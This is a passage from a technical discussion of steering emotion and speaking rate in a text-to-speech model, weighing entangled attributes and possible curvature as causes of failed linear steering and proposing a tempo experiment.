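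Entangled attributes are the other well-supported cause. Steering the flow-matching module changed the voice along with the emotion, and anger and surprise shared most of their vectors with happiness. More recordings would not separate these emotions if they sound alike in most respects. According to Kuli's summary, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) found that several features carry emotion and that changing a chosen subset worked better than one overall shift. This edit is still linear, but it changes less of what the attributes share.

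The evidence for curvature is weakest, mainly because none of these experiments tested for it. Clamping along the same straight direction avoided most of the collapse under strong slowing, so the collapse is weak evidence for a curve. Speaking rate would be convenient for testing curvature because software can produce the same sentence at many tempos. If the mean states for twenty tempos lay along a curve, steering through them in order should give better speech at the extremes than clamping along a single line.
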